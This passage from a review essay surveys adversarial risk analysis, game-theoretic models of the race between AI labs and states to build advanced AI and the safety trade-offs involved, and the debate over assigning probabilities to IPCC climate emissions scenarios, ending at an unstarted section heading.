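Critics can object that the level at which the client stops reasoning is arbitrary. Banks and colleagues reply that people rarely think more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. A client can also test whether the last assumption matters, and in the air-marshal and regulator examples it doesn't.

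It matters much more if the opponent learns from the client's move. In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, a defender has secretly divided its resources equally between two sites, but thinks the attacker believes that site 1 has more. The attacker will see any resources that the defender moves. The defender's best option is to move 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2, which leaves site 1 with 35% and gives a 94% chance that the attacker chooses site 2. The attack then fails about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if both sites are equally protected. But if the defender has misjudged the attacker's beliefs and the attack comes at site 1, it fails only 35% of the time. Rios and Rios Insua advise gathering more intelligence before acting if the recommendation depends on what the attacker is assumed to believe.

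The method also needs many inputs. Banks and colleagues count four sets for standard game theory (each side's utilities and each side's probabilities for the outcomes). They count five for adversarial risk analysis if the client directly estimates what the opponent expects the client to do, and seven if the client goes one level deeper. Rios and Rios Insua reply that splitting the problem lets different experts supply the parts they know. Rough ranges may be enough, but the client has to test them. For example, if the developer's gain from racing could be as high as 20, a fine of 10 would leave a 35% probability of racing, and strict regulation would barely beat lax regulation (−10.05 against −10.2).

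Another objection is that real actors don't always maximise expected utility. Rios and Rios Insua cite research suggesting that terrorists do tend to direct their limited resources to attacks that are likely to succeed and cause significant damage. They add that the client can substitute a different model of how the opponent decides. Banks and colleagues would let an unsure client combine several models, for example by assigning a probability of one third each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, one who doesn't think strategically and one who responds to a non-strategic client. Rajala used only one type of attacker reasoning in the case studies because every model needs its own inputs.

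The hardest objection to answer is that the method considers only one client's interests. When Rajala limited the water utility's budget to €4,800, the best option was to buy no protection and spend €600 on insurance that covers 90% of the losses. This makes sense for the utility's finances, but the insurer can't restore the town's water during an attack. Rajala also notes that a well-defended company may divert attackers to its neighbours, so each company can follow good advice without making the group any safer. A national regulator could make the same mistake by counting a developer that moves abroad to race as a success. The regulator could include moving abroad among the developer's options and the resulting harm in its own utility function, but the method won't prompt it to count harm in other countries.

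## Game models of the race to develop advanced AI

A game model of the AI race takes the players' payoffs as inputs and derives how fast they move and how much safety they give up. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and different payoffs lead to opposite conclusions about whether danger restrains the players.

### Safety, capability and information about rivals

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known early model, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a less capable team can catch up by choosing a lower $s$. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

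A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=1$, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$, so the expected gain is $se\varepsilon/\mu$. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss balance at $s=\mu/(en)$, which gives a disaster risk of $1-\mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$.

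If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of $\Delta$ it can afford a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to 1, before the second team would find it worthwhile to undercut it. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Capability range $\mu$ | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
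|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to cut corners. Learning about rivals can still help teams that already know their own capability if they are less hostile, as the last row shows.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft of work published in a journal in 2024, traces this result to the original model's extreme assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. The paper's two-player version uses a contest success function, which turns a gap in performance into a probability of winning. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead matters.

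Public information then has two opposing effects. Players who learn that they are far apart compete less, while players who learn that they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In moderately decisive races, public information is often safer than private information.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, the risk rises, partly because players who are behind take less care and partly because each player can rely on the other's precautions. They cite work by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap between the players raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A policy of publishing test results could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the labs are and how much a small lead is worth.

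### The preemption model and its "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, reaches the bleakest conclusion of the recent models. Two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the AI is safe and produces a prize $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state $D$. The expected payoffs are

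$$\text{leader}=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad \text{follower}=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

A state prefers leading to following if the first payoff is larger. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the state deploys once the prize exceeds

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

For example, let $I=10$, $D=1{,}000$, $\pi=0.8$ and $S=0$. A state prefers leading to following whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but leading has a positive expected payoff only when the prize is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. At a prize of 100, the expected payoff is −130 for leading and −200 for following, so each state tries to deploy first even though its expected payoff is negative. If $D$ doubled, the region's upper limit would rise to 512.5 and its lower limit would stay at 12.5.

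A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, then leading reduces its expected loss from 300 to 200. This incentive grows with the size of the loss, so the state most afraid of a catastrophe may race hardest.

Tan considers two remedies. The first would require a state to post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed unsafely. Collateral of $2D$ would delay deployment until the two states' combined expected payoff was positive, which in the example means a prize above 512.5. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so collateral is better suited to severe but survivable accidents. The second remedy is an agreement that would give the follower about 49% of the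 prize.

The result depends on comparing leading only with following. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −130 or −200, so a state confident that its rival would wait should wait too. Tan replies that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may be realistic, but then the model assumes that the rival races and shows only that fear of catastrophe wouldn't make the other state hold back.

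### A moratorium in each state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) comes to a more hopeful conclusion about two states seeking superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth $1-W$, and both states lose $C$ in a catastrophe.

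Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and $s=0.85$ the safety level of a racing state. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^{B}$, where $B=(1-s)/\sigma$ and $\sigma$ measures technological uncertainty. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

$$C\ \ge\ \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P)-1,$$

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

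$$C\ \ge\ \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P)-1.$$

With equal states, a winner-takes-all prize ($W=1$) and little uncertainty ($\sigma=0.1$), both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. In between, each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

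When one state has a clear lead, it may pause while the other state races. With a capability gap of 0.2 and a catastrophe cost of 2, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because it has little to lose, and wins 38% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then 5.7%, compared with 15% if both race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence may show whether $C$ is rising or falling, but not whether it is closer to 1 or 9. For example, a poll in which 61% of Americans see AI as a risk to humanity doesn't show how a government would weigh that risk against losing to a rival.

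The thresholds are fairly low because states lose nothing by pausing together in this model. Superintelligence still arrives, with no risk, and two equal states still have an even chance of winning. Under a moratorium, everyone usually goes without the technology for some time. If states lost something by waiting, a catastrophe would have to be worse before they agreed to pause.

### Two firms that can slow down together

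In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily.

Each firm can change its development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, firm $i$ earns

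$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j},$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability, $A_j$ is its rival's, and $\alpha>\beta>0$.

The main result is easiest to see if the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant, $\lambda$. Two firms on the threshold can race, or they can pace, which means advancing at speed $g$ with no risk. Racing together makes their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than this, permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium, because either firm would do better by racing. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can remove the danger for a while by slowing to speed $g$, but it gives up profit growth of $(1-g)\alpha$. If $\lambda$ is larger than that, the firm slows down, so racing at all times can't be an equilibrium. If $\lambda$ is between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

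With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, two firms starting on the threshold may either pace forever and avoid disaster, or race forever, which makes an eventual disaster certain. At the discount rate in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, pacing is worth about 16% more to each firm than racing, but neither firm can bring it about alone.

Two kinds of safety progress have opposite effects on pacing. If the threshold advances faster, at $g=0.75$, the cutoffs drop to 0.25 and 0.5 and only the pacing equilibrium remains. If instead a new technique halves the disaster rate above the threshold, to 0.45, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Safer technology can therefore start a race, as it did in the earlier two-lab example.

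Pacing also requires each firm to notice quickly when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. In the example with a rate of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing firm's profits would more than triple if its rival stood still. An outside evaluator who reported on internal models would shorten the delay.

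*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) presents a companion model in which firms that stop cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster.

In the model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. In a simplified case where firms want to stop only if their rival stops too, low trust makes racing until disaster the only equilibrium. With intermediate trust, the firms could also stop immediately. Speeding up monitoring can then do harm at first, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. Very fast monitoring makes stopping possible again.

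### A calibrated race and the White House Accord

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) attaches dates and probabilities to a particular race, while the models described so far show only which way a change pushes the players. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

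In Gan's model, developing advanced AI earlier raises a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the hazard, partly because safety researchers have had less time to learn. The probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the cumulative hazard. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay would lower cumulative hazard by at least

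$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)p.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and $p$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains $N$ because each lab's own research produces only part of the hazard, and the lab ignores the harm to its rivals. The second term is the incentive to win the prize. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is $3\times0.0025+0.075\times2\times0.5$, or about 0.083. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint value, a reduction of only 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay.

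The labs therefore race through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the probability would be 12%. If each lab counted all the hazard it caused but still competed for the prize, the probability would be 33%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than deriving them, then chose $\kappa$ so that racing labs would devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, as the example assumes. The model therefore calculates how strong the competition would have to be to produce such a race. If the prize depended half as strongly on speed, the labs would devote 8% of their computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

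Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed with the US president on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan represents its audits as a possible increase in safety effort:

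| Change | Racing labs' capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety share rises from 5% to 25% at every lab | 75% | 54% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| One lab adopts the common rule's pace | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All labs follow the common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

In the third row, the probability would have been 63% if the labs had kept their old research share, so speeding up cancels about a quarter of the benefit. This effect is much milder than the reversal in the two-lab example because Gan's labs are already racing.

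Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each lab's gain from speed unchanged. This conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan models the accord. An audit that led a board to postpone a release would affect speed as well as safety, but audits in Gan's model can't affect speed. Gan also notes that the model doesn't measure how well the accord's monitoring would work. The estimate that a voluntary slowdown by one lab would achieve only 27% of the common rule's benefit is more informative than the conclusion about the accord, because it includes the rivals' response.

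### A regulator as a player

In the models above, the modeller changes policy from outside the game. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) makes the regulator a player, though its game models a supply chain rather than a race between rivals. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum safety standard, with strict penalties. A company then builds a general-purpose AI and chooses its initial safety and performance. Finally, specialists adapt the AI for particular uses and split the revenue with the company under terms they bargained over in advance.

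A weak standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, perhaps because the general-purpose company does less safety work when it knows the law will make the specialists do some. Suitable standards for both can raise safety and performance above the unregulated level, because each side's obligation is a commitment the other can rely on.

A chance node for "safety regulation: weak or strong" would not capture this effect, which depends on whom the standard covers and who moves next. But the regulator here only sets and enforces a rule. Modeling a government that might relax the rule to help its own companies win a race would require further decisions and payoffs, as in the multi-agent influence diagram with a government and two developers.

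Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study policy in a race between firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some environments, but the models give no general ranking of these policies.

### Where the models disagree

| Model | What the players choose | Main result | Assumption behind it |
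|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose safety once | Knowing capabilities can raise risk | The slightest lead wins |
| Emery and colleagues | Two players choose safety once | Public information is often safer than private | Luck also affects who wins |
| Tan | Two states choose when to deploy | A worse catastrophe doesn't deter | A state that waits faces the same risk from its rival |
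| Roussel and colleagues | Two states race or pause | A costly enough catastrophe makes both pause | Pausing lowers the risk and has no cost if mutual |
| Fudenberg and Koh (pacing) | Two firms adjust their speed | Danger can make pacing an equilibrium | Firms see and answer each other's moves |
| Gan | Labs fix a research share | Labs go much faster than a common rule would allow | Early arrival wins a large prize |
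| *The Backfiring Effect* | Regulator, AI company and specialists move in turn | A weak, partial standard can lower safety | The company anticipates the specialists' duties |

The sharpest disagreement is about whether a worse catastrophe would restrain the players. Tan finds that it wouldn't, while Roussel and colleagues find that it would, and their formulas show why. Suppose two equal states are racing and one pauses. In the moratorium model, the pausing state still has an 18% chance of winning safely, so pausing lowers the risk from 15% to about 12%. This reduction matters more when the catastrophe is worse. If the pausing state had no chance of winning, pausing wouldn't change the risk, $C$ would drop out of the comparison, and the state would race no matter how bad the catastrophe was, as Tan finds.

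The disagreement is over whether one actor's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. It can do so because the cautious actor may win anyway, because the frontier advances more slowly, or because the rival slows down in response. According to Tan, the third possibility explains the contrast with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players can still choose to cooperate before the race begins. Their cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's gain.

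Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise describe the race as a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions that usually motivate racing: superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and states want above all to survive. They argue that these assumptions also make the race too dangerous to want. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly suggests that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

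Leaders of AI companies have described their situation as a trust problem. Fudenberg and Koh report that when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. Both men have an interest in appearing responsible, so their public statements are only modest evidence about their companies' payoffs.

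The models also seem to disagree about transparency because they describe different kinds of information. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams learn each other's capabilities and then make a single choice, so no team can reward a rival for being careful. In the pacing model, firms see each other's progress and can respond, which gives each a reason not to speed up. Gan assumes that every lab immediately publishes its findings about capability. In that model, no lab can get ahead, and all of them slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, publication would come with delays, and foreign rivals could read it too.

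In most of the models, risk rises with the number of competitors, but for different reasons. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide a fixed pool of resources, and a more fragmented industry puts more of it into speed. In Gan's model, each new lab has its own computing power, so a fourth lab adds both rivalry and resources, raising the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. In the Armstrong model, extra teams can reduce risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners on safety.

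### Objections and the modellers' replies

Critics can object, with some justification, that modellers get the conclusion they want by choosing the payoffs, since a small change can turn a race into a pause. Modellers can respond by publishing the thresholds at which the conclusion changes and letting readers supply the values. The web essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* does this with sliders for the reader's own estimates, such as the probability of doom. A threshold is useful when all plausible values fall on one side of it, which may well not be true of estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning.

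*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that most models assume a winner-takes-all arms race, although several AI systems could coexist and labs can share safety tests or profits. Some modellers vary this assumption. In the moratorium model, when the winner's advantage is lowered from 1 to 0.7, the level at which equal states can agree to pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

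The models also treat each firm or state as a single decision maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a US government also plays an electoral game, in which a short-term gain may conflict with the country's long-term interest. They argue that the simplification keeps the model understandable, and they justify using two states by the concentration of computing power and talent. Tan argues that extra players wouldn't change the cancellation result, since every player would still suffer the same catastrophe. Neither reply covers disagreement within a company, such as a safety team that wants to delay a release that managers want to bring forward.

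Forecasting is a more serious problem when a game has several equilibria, because the modeller may have to guess which one will occur. Fudenberg and Koh partly avoid this by deriving an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. Under certain conditions, the limit holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium, but it may be too high to settle a practical decision.

None of the models produces a calibrated probability of racing. Gan comes closest, but describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates. When Gan repeats the main calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Racing is still faster than the common rule, so the direction of the result is more robust than its size. But even the direction depends on people responding as the model assumes, and participants in the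 laboratory race that Pham and colleagues analysed often did not respond that way.

### Using a race model to fill a node

A modeller can still use a race model inside a larger risk network. For example, the moratorium model could have two equal states, little uncertainty and a 15% chance of catastrophe if both race. A modeller who doesn't know how bad the states think a catastrophe would be could give probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% to losses of 1, 4 and 12 times the value of a safe win. Where both racing and pausing are equilibria, the modeller could give racing a probability of 60%.

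The thresholds then fill in a conditional probability table for "both states race", with the winner's advantage and the cost of catastrophe as its parents:

| Winner's advantage | Cost 1 | Cost 4 | Cost 12 | Average probability of racing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 60% | 9.0% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 48% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 2.7% |

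The first row gives the same 60% that an expert might have given directly. The other rows show what an agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence could achieve. Cutting the winner's advantage from 0.7 to 0.4 helps more than cutting it from 1 to 0.7, because it removes the racing equilibrium in the most likely case.

The modeller must also keep the game consistent with the rest of the network. Suppose the winner's advantage is 1 and another node represents a safety technique that halves the risk from racing, to 7.5%, without changing anyone's speed. If the table stays the same, the probability of catastrophe falls from 9% to 4.5%. But the technique also raises the two thresholds, from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 4.2 and 20.5. States that put the cost at 4 now race for certain, and those that put it at 12 may race. The probability of racing rises to 92%, so the probability of catastrophe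 falls only to 6.9%.

The modeller directly supplied the probabilities for the cost of catastrophe and the 60% probability of racing when there are two equilibria. If that 60% were 20%, the probability of racing in the first row would fall from 60% to 40%.

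## The debate over probabilities for climate emissions scenarios

Most of the methods described so far produce a probability for what people will do. Climate researchers have often instead described several ways the century could unfold and worked out the emissions in each, without saying how likely any of them is. Future warming depends on choices about energy, family size and climate policy that people haven't made yet, and researchers have argued since 2001 about whether to put probabilities on those choices.

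### The 40 scenarios of 2000

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 emissions scenarios. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* (O'Neill, 2003) explains how the IPCC built them. It first wrote four "storylines" about the 21st century, which differ in whether the world's regions converge and in whether people put economic or environmental goals first. It then picked paths for population and economic output that seemed to fit each storyline, and six modelling teams calculated the emissions. Annual carbon dioxide emissions grow about fivefold by 2100 in some scenarios and end below their starting level in others. Using 35 of the scenarios, the IPCC estimated that the world would warm by 1.4°C to 5.8°C over the century.

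None of the emissions scenarios in the IPCC report includes new climate policies. They all make the same assumption about what governments will do about the climate, but their assumptions about other human behaviour vary widely. *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) quotes the report as treating the scenarios as "equally possible". This doesn't mean they are equally probable. A tossed coin can land on heads or on its edge, but heads is much more likely.

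### Schneider's objection and the authors' reply

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that if experts didn't supply probabilities, users and policymakers would make up their own, which he thought would be worse than considered expert estimates. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) recounts his point that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they also hear how likely it is. Pittock, Jones and Mitchell took the same side in a 2001 letter to *Nature*, *Probabilities will help us plan for climate change*.

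Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, disagreed. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they called for research on all the potential outcomes instead of guesses about which was most likely. According to O'Neill, they argued that an analyst would need probabilities not only for population, economic growth, technology and diets, but also for how these factors affect each other. They thought this would make the uncertainty unmanageable, and that experts who assigned probabilities anyway would be hiding that uncertainty.

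Defenders of the scenarios can add that the 21st century happens only once, so nobody can count how often each storyline comes true. This is a good reason not to treat the probabilities as measured frequencies, but it doesn't rule out treating them as degrees of belief, which Kadane and Larkey thought a player could hold about any single choice by a rival.

A harder problem is that people may change their behaviour after reading the forecasts. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, conclude that behaviour influenced by information about the future is largely intractable to predict. They considered it unresolved whether probabilities help people adapt to climate change, because the answer depends on the purpose of the analysis, its timescale and even the analyst's training.

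Users did what Schneider had predicted. In 2001, Wigley and Raper gave every scenario the same probability to estimate the chances of different amounts of warming. That choice makes the forecast depend on how many scenarios each team wrote. If the teams had added ten more scenarios with low emissions, the estimated warming would have fallen, although nothing in the world had changed. Schenk and Lensink found one writer who took the scenario with the heaviest fossil fuel use as "business as usual". Even some people who wrote the report called a different storyline "dynamics as usual" in other publications.

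These cases show that withholding probabilities doesn't keep readers from using them, but not that experts would have supplied good ones. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) sets out both positions: experts have techniques for controlling known biases, but their probabilities may misrepresent an uncertainty this deep.

### Choosing a policy that does well in many futures

Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, also contributed to a proposal that keeps both probabilities and scenarios. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways of using an uncertain model. In "predict-then-act", experts agree on probabilities and the analyst then finds the policy with the highest expected utility. In "assess-risk-of-policy", the analyst starts from the available policies and looks for the futures in which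 each would fail.

Lempert and colleagues think predict-then-act fails under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or what to value. Probabilities elicited in these conditions may be wrong and lead decision makers to concentrate resources too narrowly. They may also believe whichever experts' probabilities suit their existing priorities.

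Their alternative is robust decision making. A computer generates a large set of plausible futures, and the analyst looks for a strategy that performs well relative to the alternatives in most of them. The analyst then describes the futures in which that strategy does badly and looks for cheap ways to hedge against them. The analyst considers probabilities only at the end, by working out how likely those bad futures would have to be to justify a different strategy.

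This can settle a decision without settling the probabilities. In an invented example, a coastal city can build a low sea wall, a high one, or a low one with foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later. The costs below, in billions of dollars, include flood damage.

| | Sea rises a little | Sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 11 |
| High wall | 4 | 4 |
| Low wall that the city can raise | 1.5 | 4.5 |

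If $p$ is the probability that the sea rises a lot, the expected costs are $1+10p$, $4$ and $1.5+3p$. The wall that the city can raise is the cheapest if $p$ is anywhere between about 7% and 83%. Engineers who put $p$ at 20% and 70% can therefore agree on what to build. (A city that looked only at the worst case, as in the choice over attack probabilities described earlier, would build the high wall.)

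Lempert and Schlesinger compared strategies that start cutting emissions at some rate and adjust that rate in response to warning signs. They found that the best near-term strategy depended mainly on the chance of drastic climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate, so policymakers could discuss those two probabilities instead of dozens.

Lempert and colleagues admit that this approach is in many respects more subjective than prediction. Analysts choose which models, ranges and strategies to include, so critics should always ask what they left out, such as how people will react. If a new sea wall encourages developers to build houses behind it, a later flood will do more damage, but analysts will discover this only if some of the simulated futures include the extra houses. Analysts who leave out probabilities therefore still need to consider how people will respond.

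Lempert and colleagues also accept that prediction is more useful when scientists can define the problem clearly, or when there are few ways to hedge. If the city could build only the low wall or the high wall, its choice would depend on whether $p$ was above 30%, so an engineer who put $p$ at 20% would have to argue with one who put it at 70%.

### Probabilities within a storyline

As a compromise, O'Neill proposed estimating probabilities within each storyline but not for the storylines themselves. Income growth this century is hard to predict, partly because nobody knows whether countries will open up to trade or close themselves off. An expert who can assume that trade barriers fall has a narrower question to answer.

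O'Neill tested the idea on population, using 1,000 equally likely simulations from an existing forecast. O'Neill ranked them by average fertility, by life expectancy and by migration between 2000 and 2050, separately for industrialised and developing regions, and divided each ranking into high, medium and low thirds. The simulations that matched a storyline's assumptions became the forecast for that storyline.

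| Storyline | World it describes | Fertility in industrialised and developing regions | Matching simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Rapid growth; regions converge | Medium; low | 7 |
| A2 | Self-reliant regions; slower growth | High; high | 32 |
| B1 | Regions converge; clean technology | Medium; low | 7 |
| B2 | Local solutions; moderate growth | Medium; medium | 14 |

For storyline A2, the forecast gave a 95% chance that world population in 2100 would be between 7 and 15 billion. The IPCC had used a single figure of 15 billion, at the top of this range. Readers of the original scenarios had no way of knowing that this figure was extreme even for a world with high fertility.

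In the table, A2 also seems more likely than A1 or B1, with more than four times as many matching simulations as either. O'Neill gives this ranking little weight because it depends largely on how strongly fertility is correlated between regions. If the two groups of regions were independent, each combination of fertility levels would match about 111 simulations. Instead, 268 have high fertility in both groups, and only 62 have medium fertility in one and low fertility in the other. O'Neill found little evidence for this correlation.

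In Bayesian network terms, O'Neill fills in the probability table for population but leaves its parent, the storyline, without probabilities. The storyline is not a decision node, even though decision nodes also lack probabilities, because a government cannot choose a whole storyline. Each one combines policies with technology, trade and attitudes that no government controls. Comparing emissions in A1 and B1 is like comparing racing and non-racing worlds in the four-node network, where part of the difference was due to regulation.

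### Asking experts and economic models

Ho and colleagues asked climate experts to judge emissions in 2100 without asking them directly for probabilities. They split the possible emissions into six ranges, and for each of the 15 pairs of ranges, experts divided a bar to show how much more likely one was than the other. People find such comparisons easier than stating probabilities, and the resulting probabilities always add up to 100%.

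Suppose an expert compares three ranges and judges A twice as likely as B, B three times as likely as C, and A four times as likely as C. These answers conflict because the first two imply that A is six times as likely as C. Taking the geometric mean of each range's ratios gives a compromise of about 56%, 32% and 12% for A, B and C. The size of the conflict also shows how consistent the expert was, and Ho and colleagues excluded the least consistent participants.

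| Study | Experts | Median estimate with mild climate policies at best | Median estimate given the Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 54 | Not asked |
| 2 | 10 | 71 | 57 |
| 3 | 18 | 63 to 68 | 46 to 48 |

The figures are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. For the third study, the text and a table in the paper's proof differ slightly. Most experts didn't consider all levels of emissions equally likely, which undermines the equal weights that Wigley and Raper used. But the experts disagreed widely, and expected to. Some of those invited refused to take part because they objected to giving scenarios probabilities at all, so the results may leave out the most sceptical experts.

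The wording of the question makes it unclear whether the two columns give what a modeller would want, the probabilities of emissions given policy. Ho and colleagues describe the second case as one in which countries carry out the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming, but they asked experts for a "realistic trajectory" given the current status of climate policies. An expert could reasonably have included the chance that governments would break their promises, especially in the third study, which took place months after the United States announced that it would leave the agreement. If so, the gap between the columns reflects a forecast of what governments will do as well as an estimate of what the treaty would achieve.

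The median across six economic models was 87 billion tonnes without new policies, compared with 58 billion for the experts. Ho and colleagues suggest that experts in the same field may share the same assumptions. They also note that the modelling exercise treated population and economic growth as independent, which may have widened its range.

In *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, Huard and colleagues used economic models to compare how likely the scenarios are. Climate models start from carbon dioxide concentrations, so they first worked out the emissions that would produce each scenario's concentrations. They then checked how often such emissions occurred in five sets of simulations from four economic models. They conclude that the highest scenario is unlikely after 2050, but find no consensus on which scenario is most likely.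 They warn that the economic models are few and don't all count the same sources of emissions.

### Inferring policy from the price of carbon

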